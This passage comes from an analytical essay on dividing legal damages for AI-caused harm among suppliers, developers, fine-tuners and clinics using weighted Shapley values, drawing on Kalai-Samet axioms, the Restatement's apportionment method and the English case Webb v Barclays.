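| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 28 | 18 | 68 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, with the supplier in a lower class | 0 | 29.3 | 20 | 70.7 |

In the random-order version of the rule, companies in a lower class always arrive before those in a higher one. The supplier therefore always arrives first, before the contaminated records can hurt anybody.

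A company in a lower class still pays for harm that it caused alone. If the clinic, rather than the supplier, were in the lower class, it would still owe the 12 for the harm it caused alone. The developer would pay the whole 48, and the supplier, developer and fine-tuner would divide the 60 in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The bills would be 10 for the supplier, 68 for the developer, 30 for the fine-tuner and 12 for the clinic.

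The weights within a lower class matter only when its members share a dividend with no one from a higher class. Suppose the supplier and the fine-tuner are both in the lower class. They pay nothing in the clinic case, because every part of the harm that involves them also involves the developer and the clinic. But if they had also caused the patient a separate loss of 40 that required both their faults and no one else's, they would divide it in the ratio 1 to 3, with the supplier paying 10 and the fine-tuner 30.

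Kalai and Samet prove that very unequal positive weights can bring the shares as close as one likes to those that classes produce. If the supplier stayed in the same class as the others but had a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, it would pay about $67 of the $120,000. For a single case, a court could therefore use a tiny weight instead of classes, but by using classes it would show explicitly that it means to charge the supplier nothing.

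### The five conditions

Kalai and Samet justify the formula with five axioms, which are conditions that a rule must satisfy in every possible game. They wrote the axioms for games in general, but each can be read in terms of damages.

The rule satisfies *efficiency*, meaning that the shares add up to v(N), the total damage. Ferey and Dehez connect this to the principle that the victim should recover the full loss and, punitive damages aside, no more.

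*Additivity.* Dividing each part of a harm and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing the total. If the patient's $120,000 consists of medical bills and lost wages, the companies' shares don't depend on whether the court handles the two together or separately. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Ferey and Dehez quote, similarly splits the damages into indivisible parts, assigns responsibility for each part, and adds up the resulting judgments. For additivity to hold, the court must use the same rule and weights for every part.

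*Positivity.* If an additional fault never reduces the damage, no company's share is negative. Nobody makes money from having contributed to the injury.

A company whose fault adds nothing to the damage of any group is a *dummy player* and pays nothing. Suppose a fifth company hosted the clinic's assistant and carelessly sent out wrong invoices. Adding this fault to any combination of the other companies' faults doesn't change the patient's injury, so the host owes the patient nothing.

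Companies form a *partnership* if their faults do damage only when all of those faults are present. They divide their joint bill as they would if they were the only companies in the case.

The main theorem is that a rule satisfies all five axioms if and only if it is a weighted Shapley value for some weight system. A variant for courts that don't want classes strengthens the positivity axiom. It requires every company to pay something if additional faults never reduce the damage and each company's fault changes the damage when added to at least one group. The only rules that satisfy the strengthened axioms are weighted Shapley values with a single class and positive weights.

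### What partnership requires

Symmetry, one of the conditions in Shapley's original theorem, requires players who are interchangeable in the game to pay the same amount. The supplier and the fine-tuner are interchangeable in the clinic case, because swapping them leaves every damage figure unchanged, so they would have to pay 15 each. Symmetry would rule out the weighted shares of 6 and 18 even if the fine-tuner had ignored a warning and the supplier had made an honest mistake. Ferey and Dehez cite economist H. Peyton Young's observation that symmetry looks harmless but depends on a judgment about what deserves equal treatment. It isn't plausible if the parties differ in another way that ought to affect their shares.

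If symmetry were dropped and not replaced, a court could split the harm equally whenever two companies were involved and use unrelated percentages whenever there were four. The partnership axiom lets companies pay different amounts but requires the differences to be consistent from one group to another.

A group of companies is a partnership in Kalai and Samet's sense if no part of the group short of the whole adds anything to the damage, whatever the companies outside it have done. As with a coalition, the members need not have agreed on anything. In the clinic case, the supplier and the fine-tuner are partners, because neither fault adds anything without the other. The developer and the clinic aren't partners, because the clinic's missing review causes damage of 12 on its own.

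With weights of 1 and 3, the supplier and the fine-tuner together pay 6 + 18 = 24. In a separate case with damages of 24, where only these two companies were at fault and both faults were necessary, the supplier would pay a quarter, or 6, and the fine-tuner three quarters, or 18. Partnership requires the amounts in the two cases to match. The developer and the clinic affect how much the two partners owe together, but not how they split it. The partners' insurers could therefore agree on a 1:3 split before the court decides what the other companies owe.

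In *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, Ertemel (2026) proves that, given conditions much like the other four, partnership is equivalent to a rule about the ratios between shares. If two members of a group both pay something towards a jointly necessary harm, the ratio between their shares stays the same when other members drop out. For example, if three companies pay 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of such a harm, the first two must pay 3/5 and 2/5 in a case without the third, which keeps the ratio between their shares at 3:2.

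A judge can therefore determine all the weights by comparing companies two at a time, but the comparisons must be consistent. If the clinic should pay twice as much as the developer when their two faults are both necessary, and the developer twice as much as the supplier, then the clinic must pay four times as much as the supplier. A judge who thinks three times would be fairer has to change one of the other two ratios.

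Courts would probably find this condition the hardest to accept. A judge might think the fine-tuner deserves most of the blame compared with the supplier alone, but less when the developer is also in the case and had assured the fine-tuner that the model could handle conflicting records. Under the Kalai-Samet rule, the judge can consider that assurance when choosing the weights, but cannot use one ratio for the 60 and another for some other part of the same damage.

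Kalai and Samet show that if partners merge into one company whose weight is the sum of theirs, the new company pays what they paid together and the other companies' shares stay the same. If the supplier and the fine-tuner merged, the new company would have a weight of 4 and pay 4/10 of the 60, which is again 24. The 97 suppliers in the earlier example were also partners, since the harm needed all their batches, which is why giving each a weight of 1/97 worked.

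Adding up the weights does not preserve the shares when the merging companies aren't partners. Suppose the developer and the fine-tuner merge into a company with a weight of 5. It would pay 5/9 of the 48 and 5/10 of the 60, or about 56.7, although the two companies separately owed only 46. The clinic's bill would fall from 68 to about 57.3. The shares change because the fine-tuner's weight now counts towards the 48, a part of the harm it had nothing to do with. A court facing an integrated company would have to weigh each of its faults separately or accept that the merger changes the shares.

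### Why these conditions lead to the formula

We can follow the short proof using the clinic's figures. Suppose a court uses an unknown rule that satisfies the five axioms.

Additivity and positivity together imply that multiplying all the damages by some number multiplies all the shares by the same number. The clinic case is 12 × u(P) + 48 × u(M, P) + 60 × u(D, M, F, P), so we can compute every share once we know how the rule divides $1 of damage in each of these three unanimity games.

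In each game, the companies outside the group are dummies and pay nothing, so by efficiency the companies inside the group pay the whole dollar. This determines the shares in the first game, where the clinic pays everything.

The weights come from how the rule divides a dollar of harm that occurs only when all four faults are present. If the supplier pays 10 cents, the developer 20, the fine-tuner 30 and the clinic 40, those amounts are the weights. Positivity guarantees that none of them is negative.

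The only game left is the one that needs just the developer's and the clinic's faults, and the partnership condition determines how they split it. When a harm needs all four faults, any smaller group of companies is a partnership, because no harm occurs until all four are at fault. The developer and the clinic are therefore partners in that game, where they pay 20 and 40 cents of a joint 60-cent bill. The partnership condition requires them to split 60 cents the same way when only their two faults are needed. In the same proportions, the developer pays 1/3 of a full dollar and the clinic pays 2/3, which match the formula's 2/6 and 4/6. The same argument works for any other group.

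Any companies that pay nothing when all four faults are needed belong to a lower class. Their weights are their shares of a harm that needs only their faults. If some of them still pay nothing, the proof repeats this step for those companies.

The formula can also be derived without partnership, from a condition that compares how much two players affect each other's shares. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) describes this condition, which goes back to the game theorists Roger Myerson, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. If the supplier had delivered clean records, the clinic would have owed 44 instead of 68, so the supplier's fault costs the clinic 24. If the clinic had kept its review, the supplier would have owed nothing instead of 6, so the clinic's fault costs the supplier 6. Dividing each amount by the weight of the company that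 bears it gives 24/4 = 6 and 6/1 = 6. For given positive weights, the weighted Shapley value is the only efficient rule that makes these two numbers equal for every pair of companies. With equal weights, each company's fault costs the other the same amount.

### The conditions don't choose the weights

In the proof, the weights came from the rule the court was already using. The five axioms would also have allowed the court to start with different weights. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the supplier would pay 24, the developer 54, the fine-tuner 12 and the clinic 30. Both this division and the one in which the clinic pays 68 satisfy the axioms.

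Whatever the weights and classes, the damage figures ensure that the clinic pays at least 12, the developer at most 108, and the supplier and the fine-tuner at most 60 each. But the clinic's share can still be anything from 12 to 120. Kalai and Samet state that no particular weights follow from their axioms, and suggest considering bargaining ability, patience or past experience. Those factors make sense when business partners divide a profit, but a clinic's patience does not reduce its responsibility for an injury.

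## Do courts already divide damages this way?

Kalai and Samet's axioms do not specify the weights, but judges and juries routinely assign percentages of responsibility. Ferey and Dehez argue that courts already combine such percentages with findings about causation in the way the weighted Shapley value does. They call the weighted Shapley value "the legal counterpart" of a two-step method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. If they are right, a court that adopted the value for AI cases would be making an existing practice explicit.

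### The Restatement's two steps

Section 26 sets out the method for damages that a jury can divide by causation. The jury first splits the damages into indivisible parts. It then divides each part by percentages of responsibility among only the people whose conduct caused that part.

One of the *Restatement*'s examples, which Ferey and Dehez quote, involves three careless people. A parks in a dangerous place and B drives into A's car. While B stands in the road inspecting the damage, C drives into B. A's parking and B's driving caused the damage to B's car, so C pays nothing towards it. Those two acts also contributed to B's injuries, along with B's decision to stand in the road and C's driving.

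Suppose the damage to the car is $6,000, the injuries come to $90,000, and the jury divides each part equally among the people who caused it. A and B each owe $3,000 for the car and $30,000 for the injuries, and C owes $30,000 for the injuries. These are the ordinary Shapley shares. B is also the victim, so B bears $33,000 of the loss and collects the other $63,000 from A and C.

The *Restatement*'s comments warn that a party may pay for more than it caused if the jury saves time by choosing one set of percentages for the whole loss. In the earlier guardrail case, where a defective latch let a passenger fall out of a car, suppose the injuries come to $100,000, and $70,000 of that would have happened even with the door shut. If the jury finds the car maker 60% responsible and applies that share to the whole $100,000, the car maker pays $60,000, although the latch added only $30,000. Under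 the two-step method, the 60% applies only to the added $30,000, so the car maker pays $18,000 and the careless driver pays the remaining $82,000.

In terms of the harm game, the jury first finds the dividends and then splits each one among the parties by weight. Unlike the Kalai-Samet rule, the *Restatement* lets the jury choose new percentages for each part. When the parties share only one part, as in the guardrail case, the two methods must give the same result.

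### Injuries that later faults make worse

Ferey and Dehez concentrate on successive injuries, which they model as *sequential liability games*. The wrongdoers act in order, and each later one aggravates the harm that the earlier ones made possible. With three wrongdoers, A causes damage d(A), then B adds d(B) and C adds d(C). None of these amounts can be negative, so the model excludes, for example, a case in which B kills a victim whom A had made ill and the law awards less for the death than for the illness.

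A group of wrongdoers causes damage only up to the first wrongdoer missing from the sequence. A and B together cause d(A) + d(B). A and C cause only d(A), because without B there is nothing for C to aggravate. B and C cause nothing without A. The court therefore needs one figure per wrongdoer instead of one per group, or four figures instead of fifteen for four companies. Ferey and Dehez consider these figures "often perfectly observable". That is plausible if, for example, a doctor examined the victim between injuries.

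A alone is responsible for d(A), A and B share d(B), and all three share d(C). With weights w(A), w(B) and w(C), they pay:

- A: d(A) + d(B) × w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)] + d(C) × w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C)]
- B: d(B) × w(B) / [w(A) + w(B)] + d(C) × w(B) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C)]
- C: d(C) × w(C) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C)]

With equal weights, C pays a third of d(C), B pays the same plus half of d(B), and A pays the same as B plus all of d(A).

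Ferey and Dehez prove that only the equal-weight version has two particular properties and also makes the shares add up to the total damage. The first, *zero immediate damage*, means that a wrongdoer who directly adds no damage pays the same as the next in line. In the parking example, A's car caused no damage until B drove into it, so A and B pay the same. The second, *upstream independence*, means that what a wrongdoer pays doesn't depend on how much damage the earlier ones caused. If the damage to B's car had been $60,000, C would still have paid $30,000.

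The proof works backwards from the end of the line. Suppose d(A) and d(B) are both zero. By zero immediate damage, all three pay the same amount, a third of d(C). By upstream independence, C still pays a third of d(C) whatever the other two amounts are. Now let d(B) be positive while d(A) is still zero. A and B must pay the same, so they split the rest equally, and B's share is half of d(B) plus a third of d(C). B's share stays the same when d(A) becomes positive, so A pays the rest.

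The zero immediate damage condition is symmetry in another form, so unequal weights violate it. If we instead require only that a wrongdoer who directly adds no damage pays a fixed multiple of what the next wrongdoer in line pays, the same proof gives the weighted formula. The upstream independence condition holds for any positive weights.

### A fall and an amputation

Ferey and Dehez's best evidence is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank Plc and Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust* (2001). Mrs Webb worked for the bank and had a weak knee from childhood polio. In January 1994 she tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and the fall left the knee unstable. A hospital consultant negligently advised amputation without telling her about the alternatives, and in February 1995 she lost the leg above the knee. Barclays settled her whole claim shortly before the trial, then sought a contribution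 from the hospital trust.

The Court of Appeal first held that the consultant's negligence did not end the bank's responsibility for what followed. According to Deka Chambers' *Medical Negligence as a novus actus interveniens* (2024), which quotes the judgment at length, the court reasoned that the fall had made Mrs Webb more vulnerable, that medical treatment was foreseeable, and that the consultant had been negligent but not grossly so. The bank and the trust were therefore liable for the same damage, and the bank could claim a contribution.

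According to Ferey and Dehez, the court valued the claim for the fall at £53,945 and the claim for the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%. Deka Chambers also reports that the bank recovered 75% of the amputation damages.

| Part of the damage | Bank pays | Trust pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fall: £53,945 | £53,945 | £0 |
| Amputation: £112,008 | £28,002 | £84,006 |
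| Total: £165,953 | £81,947 | £84,006 |

This is the weighted Shapley value with weights of 1 for the bank and 3 for the trust. With equal weights, the trust would have paid £56,004.

The weights mattered less than the disputed question of whether Mrs Webb would have kept her leg with proper advice. The trust owed something only if she would have, and the trial judge had found too little evidence to decide either way. The law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain explained in *Loss of Chance?* (2002) that he valued her lost chance of avoiding the amputation at 40% and admitted that this valuation was speculative. Before the appeal, the parties agreed that the right test was the balance of probabilities, and the Court of Appeal found that she would probably have refused the amputation.

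We can use each answer in the harm game with the same 25:75 split. If she would have lost the leg anyway, the trust owes nothing. If we treat the 40% chance as expected damage, the shared part is £44,803 and the trust owes £33,602. On the Court of Appeal's finding, it owes £84,006. Replacing the 40% chance with that finding adds £50,404 to what the trust owes, compared with £28,002 for replacing equal weights with 25:75.

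### Divisions that nobody can object to

Ferey and Dehez call a judgment unobjectionable if no wrongdoer or group of wrongdoers pays less than the damage it would have caused alone or more than the damage it added. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the *core*. The two conditions are equivalent because the payments add up to the total damage. If one group pays at least what it would have caused alone, everyone else pays at most what they added.

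In *Webb*, a split is in the core only if the bank pays at least the £53,945 for the fall and the trust pays no more than the £112,008 for the amputation. If the court had applied the bank's 25% to the total damages, the bank would have paid only £41,488, and the trust could have objected that the fall alone had done more damage than that. Any split of the amputation damages is in the core, even if the bank or the trust pays all of them.

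Monderer, Samet and Shapley (1992), in *Weighted Values and the Core*, proved that every division in the core of any game is a weighted Shapley value for some weight system, which may need ranked classes. For example, to put the whole cost of the amputation on the trust, the court would place the bank in a lower class, and the bank would still pay for the fall.

The converse, that every weighted Shapley value is in the core, holds for *convex* games, in which a fault adds at least as much damage to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. Sequential liability games are convex, so a court dividing a successive injury can choose any weights without giving anybody grounds to object. The converse fails in some other games. For instance, if either of two faults would have been enough to cause the whole harm, the core is empty, although the rule still produces shares.

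### What a judgment reveals about the weights

Dehez and Ferey write that, for courts, the theorem means "acceptable judgments reveal weights". In *Webb*, dividing the trust's £84,006 by the £112,008 for the amputation gives the trust's weight as 75%, the figure the judges announced.

The calculation produces weights even when the judges had none in mind. Suppose the court had ignored the two parts of the damage and told the bank and the trust to pay half the bill each. Each would have paid £82,976.50, and the calculation would have given weights of about 26% and 74%. Judged by these weights, a court that ignored causation would have looked almost the same as the court that decided *Webb*.

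We can also find weights that fit any three-party judgment in the core. The judgment sets two amounts freely, because the third follows from the total, and the weights contain two free ratios. Weights worked out from a single judgment therefore add no information to it, and we can't use them to learn how the judges reached it or whether the percentages were fair. We would learn more if researchers compared many judgments and found that courts gave similar weights to parties with similar faults.

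The theorem is also compatible with opposite views of the law, so it can't help a judge choose between them. If the *Webb* court had held that the consultant's negligence broke the chain of causation, the trust would have owed the full £112,008, which is also in the core. English judges disagree about when negligent treatment should break the chain. In a 2023 case, *Jenkinson v Hertfordshire County Council*, a man had broken his ankle in an uncovered manhole or drain, and the council wanted to argue that surgeons had then treated him negligently. A lower judge refused because he took *Webb* to mean that only gross negligence could break the chain. The High Court allowed the argument and said there was no such special rule. According to *Novus Actus Interveniens* (Marnham, 2023), a court should now ask whether the treatment was so bad that it would be unfair to hold the original wrongdoer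 responsible for its consequences.

The reasoning in *Webb* is better evidence than the theorem, because the judges separated the two parts and then set percentages for the shared one. An earlier decision of the same court, *Rahman v Arearose Limited and Another, University College London, NHS Trust* (2000), fits less well. A man assaulted at work had negligent surgery on his eye and went blind in it. The employer was liable for the assault. Without the assault there would have been no surgery, so in the harm game the employer and the hospital trust would share the blindness as well as the later psychological harm. Marnham reports, however, that the trust alone was responsible for the blindness, while the court held that both wrongs had contributed to the psychological harm. No single set of weights would give the employer a share of the psychological harm but none of the blindness.

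Several of the American cases Ferey and Dehez cite show only that courts accept the counterfactual estimates the method needs. In *Hillrichs v. Avco*, a man lost his fingers in a corn harvester that had no emergency stop, and the court held that a jury could estimate how much worse the lack of one had made his injury. In *Reed v. Chrysler*, the question was how much less a passenger would have suffered if the car's roof had been metal instead of the fibreglass that shattered. Ferey and Dehez don't describe either court dividing the shared part by weight.

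In another of their cases, the court did not follow the two-step method and stopped after dividing by causation. A ship's crew carelessly started a fire, and the owner of the dock carelessly sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court held the dock owner liable for all of the further damage. The *Restatement*'s reporters criticised this because the crew's fire was also a cause of that damage, so the two sides should have shared it. Ferey and Dehez's model can still describe the result by putting the ship's side in a lower class.

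Ferey and Dehez published their article fifteen years after *Webb*, and they name no court that has cited the Shapley value. They present the model as a way to make judges aware of "the implicit logic they use". For two wrongdoers and one aggravated injury, that fairly describes the *Webb* judgment, but the arithmetic is then simple enough for a judge to do without game theory. The axioms are more useful when three or more companies share several parts of a harm, and *Webb* doesn't show whether courts would follow the formula there.

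### Which AI harms are sequential

An AI error whose harm is made worse by a later deployment failure has the same structure as *Webb*. Suppose a developer's faulty model causes a hospital to give a patient the wrong drug, and one day's treatment does $30,000 of damage. The model then issues a warning, but the hospital has carelessly switched off its alerts and continues the treatment for a week, which adds $90,000. The patient's records from the first day help separate the two amounts. If the court holds the developer 25% responsible for the aggravation, the developer pays $52,500 and the hospital $67,500. The developer would probably first argue that ignoring warnings for a week was so careless that it broke the chain of causation.

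The clinic case also fits the formula, though its patient was injured only once. The clinic comes first in line, followed by the developer, the data supplier and the fine-tuner, with added damages of 12, 48, 0 and 60 (in thousands of dollars). With equal weights, the formula produces the same shares as before: 51, 39, 15 and 15. The clinic was the last of the four to act, so the line doesn't follow the order of events. The formula still works because no fault in the line could do harm without the ones before it. The court would still need only four figures, but it would have to estimate how they divide the 120 instead of reading them off the medical records, because no doctor could have examined the patient after the first 12 and before the next 48.

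Other AI harms are not sequential. In a sequential game, only the first wrongdoer in line can cause damage alone. But if a developer's model sometimes outputs made-up doses and a clinic's outdated drug database sometimes supplies wrong ones, each fault can injure patients without the other. The weighted Shapley value still applies here, though the court again needs a separate damage figure for every group of wrongdoers.

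Harm that builds up from many similar sources doesn't fit either. Ferey and Dehez give the example of asbestos, where later exposures would still add to the risk of disease if one company's exposure were removed from the victim's history. A lending model trained on biased records from a dozen suppliers could be similar, since the other eleven suppliers' records would still add to the bias if one supplier had delivered fair records. For asbestos, Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models of exposure and disease to estimate the expected damage from each group of companies. A court would need a comparable model of how each supplier's records affect lending decisions.

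A supply chain can also branch, as when one developer's model feeds several products and some of those feed others. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) proposes weights for losses that spread through a network. Parties that appear on many of the possible paths, especially the shorter ones, receive higher weights, and parties that only suffer losses receive none. These weights are the Shapley value of a related game, and a shortcut exists for computing them even in large networks. They depend on a party's position in the network, whereas the judges in *Webb* chose 25% and 75% by comparing how responsible the bank and the trust were for the amputation.

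## What should the weights measure, and who should set them?

The judges in *Webb* held the hospital trust three times as responsible for the amputation as the bank. Before a court could choose such a ratio in an AI case, it would have to decide what "responsible" means. In the clinic case, the developer knew the model best, the clinic could have stopped the whole injury, and the fine-tuner may have skipped the cheapest precaution, so each of these standards would make a different company the most responsible. Game theory offers little help in choosing among them. Kalai and Samet mention bargaining ability as something the weights might measure, but Haeringer (1998) objects in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* that they don't measure bargaining power even in business, a point that goes back to Owen's *A Note on the Shapley Value*.

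### Blame and causation in the legal tests

Section 8 of the *Restatement* lists two kinds of factor for juries to consider when assigning percentages of responsibility. One is the nature of each person's conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the "strength of the causal connection" between the conduct and the harm. The UK's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to order a "just and equitable" contribution in light of each person's responsibility for the damage, but it lists no factors. French judges consider how serious each fault was and its role in causing the harm.

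British judges have also read "responsibility" as a mixture of blame and causation. Goudkamp and Klar, in *Apportionment of Damages for Contributory Negligence*, trace this to a 1949 case in which a man was riding on the steps of a dustcart when it collided with a bus. Lord Justice Denning said that standing there was just as potent a cause of harm whether the person was a careless employee or a boy at play, although the blame could be very different. He didn't explain how to judge whether one cause is more potent than another, and later judges rarely have. Goudkamp and Klar write about victims whose own carelessness reduces their damages, but they note that much the same rules usually govern contribution between defendants.

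In practice, judges assessing causation also consider factors such as knowledge and control. An Australian judge held in 2015 that a defendant's breach had more causal potency because the defendant had superior "knowledge, expertise and control". In another Australian case, a driver pulled out in front of a cyclist, and the judge rated the driver's negligence as the more potent cause because the driver was in control of the situation. A judge who considers knowledge and control again when assessing blame counts them twice. Canadian courts avoid this by comparing fault alone, and Goudkamp and Klar think other countries should do the same.

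### Paying twice for the same cause

The weighted Shapley value makes double counting easier to see, because the harm game already measures each company's causal role. Suppose a court also bases the weights on that role, measured by the damage that would have been avoided if one company alone had taken care. In the clinic case, that damage is $60,000 for the data supplier, $108,000 for the developer, $60,000 for the fine-tuner and $120,000 for the clinic.

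*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI agents. It defines a party's causal contribution as the fall in the probability of harm when that party's relevant decisions are removed or neutralised, and makes responsibility proportional to that contribution if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If we divided the 120 directly in proportion to the four damage figures, the clinic would pay about 41. That would be a different sharing rule from weighted Shapley, but it would count causation only once.

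If we instead use the four figures as weights in the Kalai-Samet rule, the supplier and the fine-tuner pay $10,300 each, the developer $41,400 and the clinic $58,000. The clinic pays $7,000 more than the $51,000 it paid with equal weights, although the court has learned nothing new about its conduct. Because its missing review was necessary for all the harm, the clinic was already paying the first $12,000 alone and sharing both other parts. Using these weights charges it for that again.

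Weights cannot measure causal differences within a single part of the harm, because every fault behind that part was necessary for it. None of the last 60 would have occurred if any one of the four faults had been absent, so a court that wants to divide the 60 unequally needs a reason other than causation.

Supporters of weights can reply that the weights should reflect only what the damage figures leave out. The figures show how much harm followed from the clinic's missing review, but not whether a manager forgot to schedule it or cancelled it after two warnings. Suppose the clinic ignored warnings while the other three companies made ordinary mistakes. If the judge gives the clinic a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1, the supplier pays 10, the developer 22, the fine-tuner 10 and the clinic 78. French judges could also combine their two criteria this way, using causal role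 to decide which companies share each part of the harm and gravity to decide how they split it.

The reply works only if judges assess blame without considering the outcome. A judge who calls the clinic's omission grave because so much harm followed is again considering causation. The gravity of a company's fault should depend on what the company knew and did before the injury.

The *Restatement*'s idea of causal strength also includes factors that the damage figures leave out, such as how remote the conduct was from the harm and when each person acted. Remoteness, like the several steps between the data supplier's error and the patient, seems to matter mainly because distant harms are harder to foresee, and a court can consider that when it assesses knowledge. Giving weight to timing would move liability towards the clinic simply because it acted last. Goudkamp and Klar compare this to an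 old, discredited rule that made a defendant pay in full if they had the last clear chance to prevent the harm.

### What is left for the weights to measure

A court could look for the following evidence in the clinic case.

| Possible weight | Data supplier | Developer | Fine-tuner | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Right to recall or correct the records | Power to repair or suspend the model | Freedom to filter the data and retrain | Power to restore the review or switch off the assistant |
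| Knowledge | Error reports from staff | Safety tests and bug reports | Test results before and after training | Complaints, logs and the developer's warnings |
| Degree of fault | Checks it skipped | Why it released the model with a known defect | Why it omitted the filter | Whether the review lapsed or a manager cancelled it |
| Cost of prevention | Checking doses against a reference | Repairing the defect | Running a filter | Reviewers' wages |
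| Profit | Price of the records | Fees from this use of the model | Fee for the job | Savings from having no reviewer |
| Size | Share of the records | Staff or revenue | Staff or revenue | Staff or patients |

Control is the most popular criterion in proposals for AI, and the one most likely to duplicate the damage figures. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) starts with a robot arm that injured a worker at a German car plant. Six parties, from the robot's maker to the insurer, denied liability, and the claim took 14 months to resolve. Shaik would allocate liability by control, foreseeability and information asymmetry, and defines control as the ability to prevent the harm. The figures of 60, 108, 60 and 120 in the harm game already measure that ability. Courts have also usually considered control before they choose weights, because it helps to decide whether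 a company was at fault. For example, a fine-tuner whose licence barred it from filtering the data may have had no duty to filter.

Knowledge is a better candidate, because the damage figures are the same whether or not a company knew of the danger. But it is easy to manipulate. Reed and colleagues observe that companies that monitor their systems poorly can plausibly claim ignorance, while those that monitor thoroughly create evidence against themselves. Hu and colleagues would therefore judge each party by what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated. Under that standard, the clinic would gain nothing by deleting its complaint logs. A developer could still try to shift weight to its customers by sending them hundreds of pages of warnings, so a court would have to ask whether the clinic could have found the relevant warning and acted on it.

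Hilbert bases responsibility on how specific each actor's intent was and how foreseeable the harm was, on a scale from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land up, but a language model's developer, like the maker of a fair die, chooses only the probabilities and not any particular answer.

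Hilbert applies this scale to five layers: the objective, training, deployment, the user's prompt, and care after deployment. These layers don't match the four companies in the clinic case. Hilbert puts data selection in the training layer with the developer's other work on the model, so the supplier, the developer and the fine-tuner would all share that layer. If all three were merely negligent, the scale would give no reason to weight them differently. Hilbert would also base each party's share on intent and causation, so a court that used those shares as weights would count causation twice.

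Degree of fault means how far each company fell short of reasonable care. Courts know this criterion best, and it can take in most of what is useful about knowledge. Alberta's statute makes the parties equally liable if a court can't establish different degrees of fault, and equal weights would be a sensible default for the same situation here. However, fault can't be used to set the weights between companies that are liable without it. For example, product liability law might make both a developer and a fine-tuner liable for a defect that neither could have found. French law looks only at causal role in such cases. In the harm game, this would mean equal weights, since the damage figures already reflect causal role.

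Omitting a cheap precaution is usually worse than omitting an expensive one, but courts already consider cost when deciding what reasonable care required. There is also no obvious formula for turning costs into weights. If the clinic's review would have cost $50,000 and the fine-tuner's filter $500, weights inversely proportional to cost would make the fine-tuner pay 100 times as much as the clinic for any harm they shared. Cost may be more useful for choosing weights that induce care than for measuring responsibility.

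Neither section 8 nor the 1978 Act mentions profit. Savings from omitting a precaution can be evidence of bad motives, but a company's overall profit depends mostly on things unrelated to its fault. If profit set the weights, a developer that sells its model at a loss would have a negative weight, which the Kalai-Samet rule doesn't allow. A corporate group could also choose which subsidiary books the profit.

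Proposals that use several criteria need a second set of weights to combine those criteria. Suppose the clinic scores 3 for control and 1 for knowledge, and the developer scores 1 and 3. If both criteria count equally, the companies have equal weights and each pays 24 of the 48 they share. If control counts for three quarters, the clinic pays 30 and the developer 18. Hu and colleagues include these second-level weights in their formula and want them recorded, but leave their values to be set for each deployment.

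### Splitting a supplier in two

As the example of the 97 suppliers showed, equal weights make the shares depend on how many companies perform a role. The effect is large even with two suppliers. Suppose two companies had supplied the clinic's data, each delivering half the records, and the last 60 required errors in both halves. Five companies would divide that 60 equally and pay 12 each. The two suppliers would together pay 24 instead of 15, and each of the other companies would pay 3 less, though the harm is the same.

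If each of the two suppliers has a weight of 1/2, they again pay 15 in total. This is Kalai and Samet's merger result (Theorem 9) applied in reverse. Partners appear in every dividend together or not at all, so replacing one company with several partners leaves the total weight in each dividend unchanged if the new weights add up to the old one.

American courts already add percentages when the law treats two parties as one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

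Kalai and Samet's Corollary 2 supports a more literal size weight, the number of members in each company. They had in mind players such as political parties and cities, which represent groups of people. The result can be applied here by replacing each company with its members, giving all the members equal weights, and treating a company as at fault only if every one of its members was. Each company's members then owe, in total, what the company would owe if its weight were its number of members.

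Weighting by size can have a perverse result for damages. Suppose three employees of the data supplier each checked the records, and the wrong doses got through only because all three missed them. Each of the other companies had one person whose mistake mattered. With weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the supplier pays 30 of the last 60. With only one checker, it would have paid 15, so the size weight doubles its charge for having more safeguards. Corollary 2 also covers companies in which any one member's mistake is enough, but it then requires the dual weighted value.

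It makes more sense to give each role a weight and divide that weight among the companies that performed the role. The case for this is strongest when one owner has split a business into subsidiaries. If the two suppliers are independent, a judge might reasonably object that there are now two careless companies, and that the second doesn't make the first less careless. Weights based on each company's degree of fault would then produce the combined 24. The theorem doesn't determine whether the role or the wrongdoer is the unit of responsibility, so the court has to decide.

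### Who fixes the numbers

A legislature could assign weights by role, for example 2 for developers and 1 for everyone else. Companies and insurers would know the ratios in advance, but a careless clinic would have the same weight as one that made an honest mistake. Companies would also have reason to lobby over the weights and to claim whichever role had the lowest. Statutes more often name a criterion and leave the numbers to the court. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

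A regulator could publish weights for each industry and revise them as incidents accumulate, but it would need to understand systems that the companies know better. Reed and colleagues suspect that only the major AI providers' own staff have the expertise to analyse some system-wide risks. If the regulator relied on those staff, the providers could influence their own weights.

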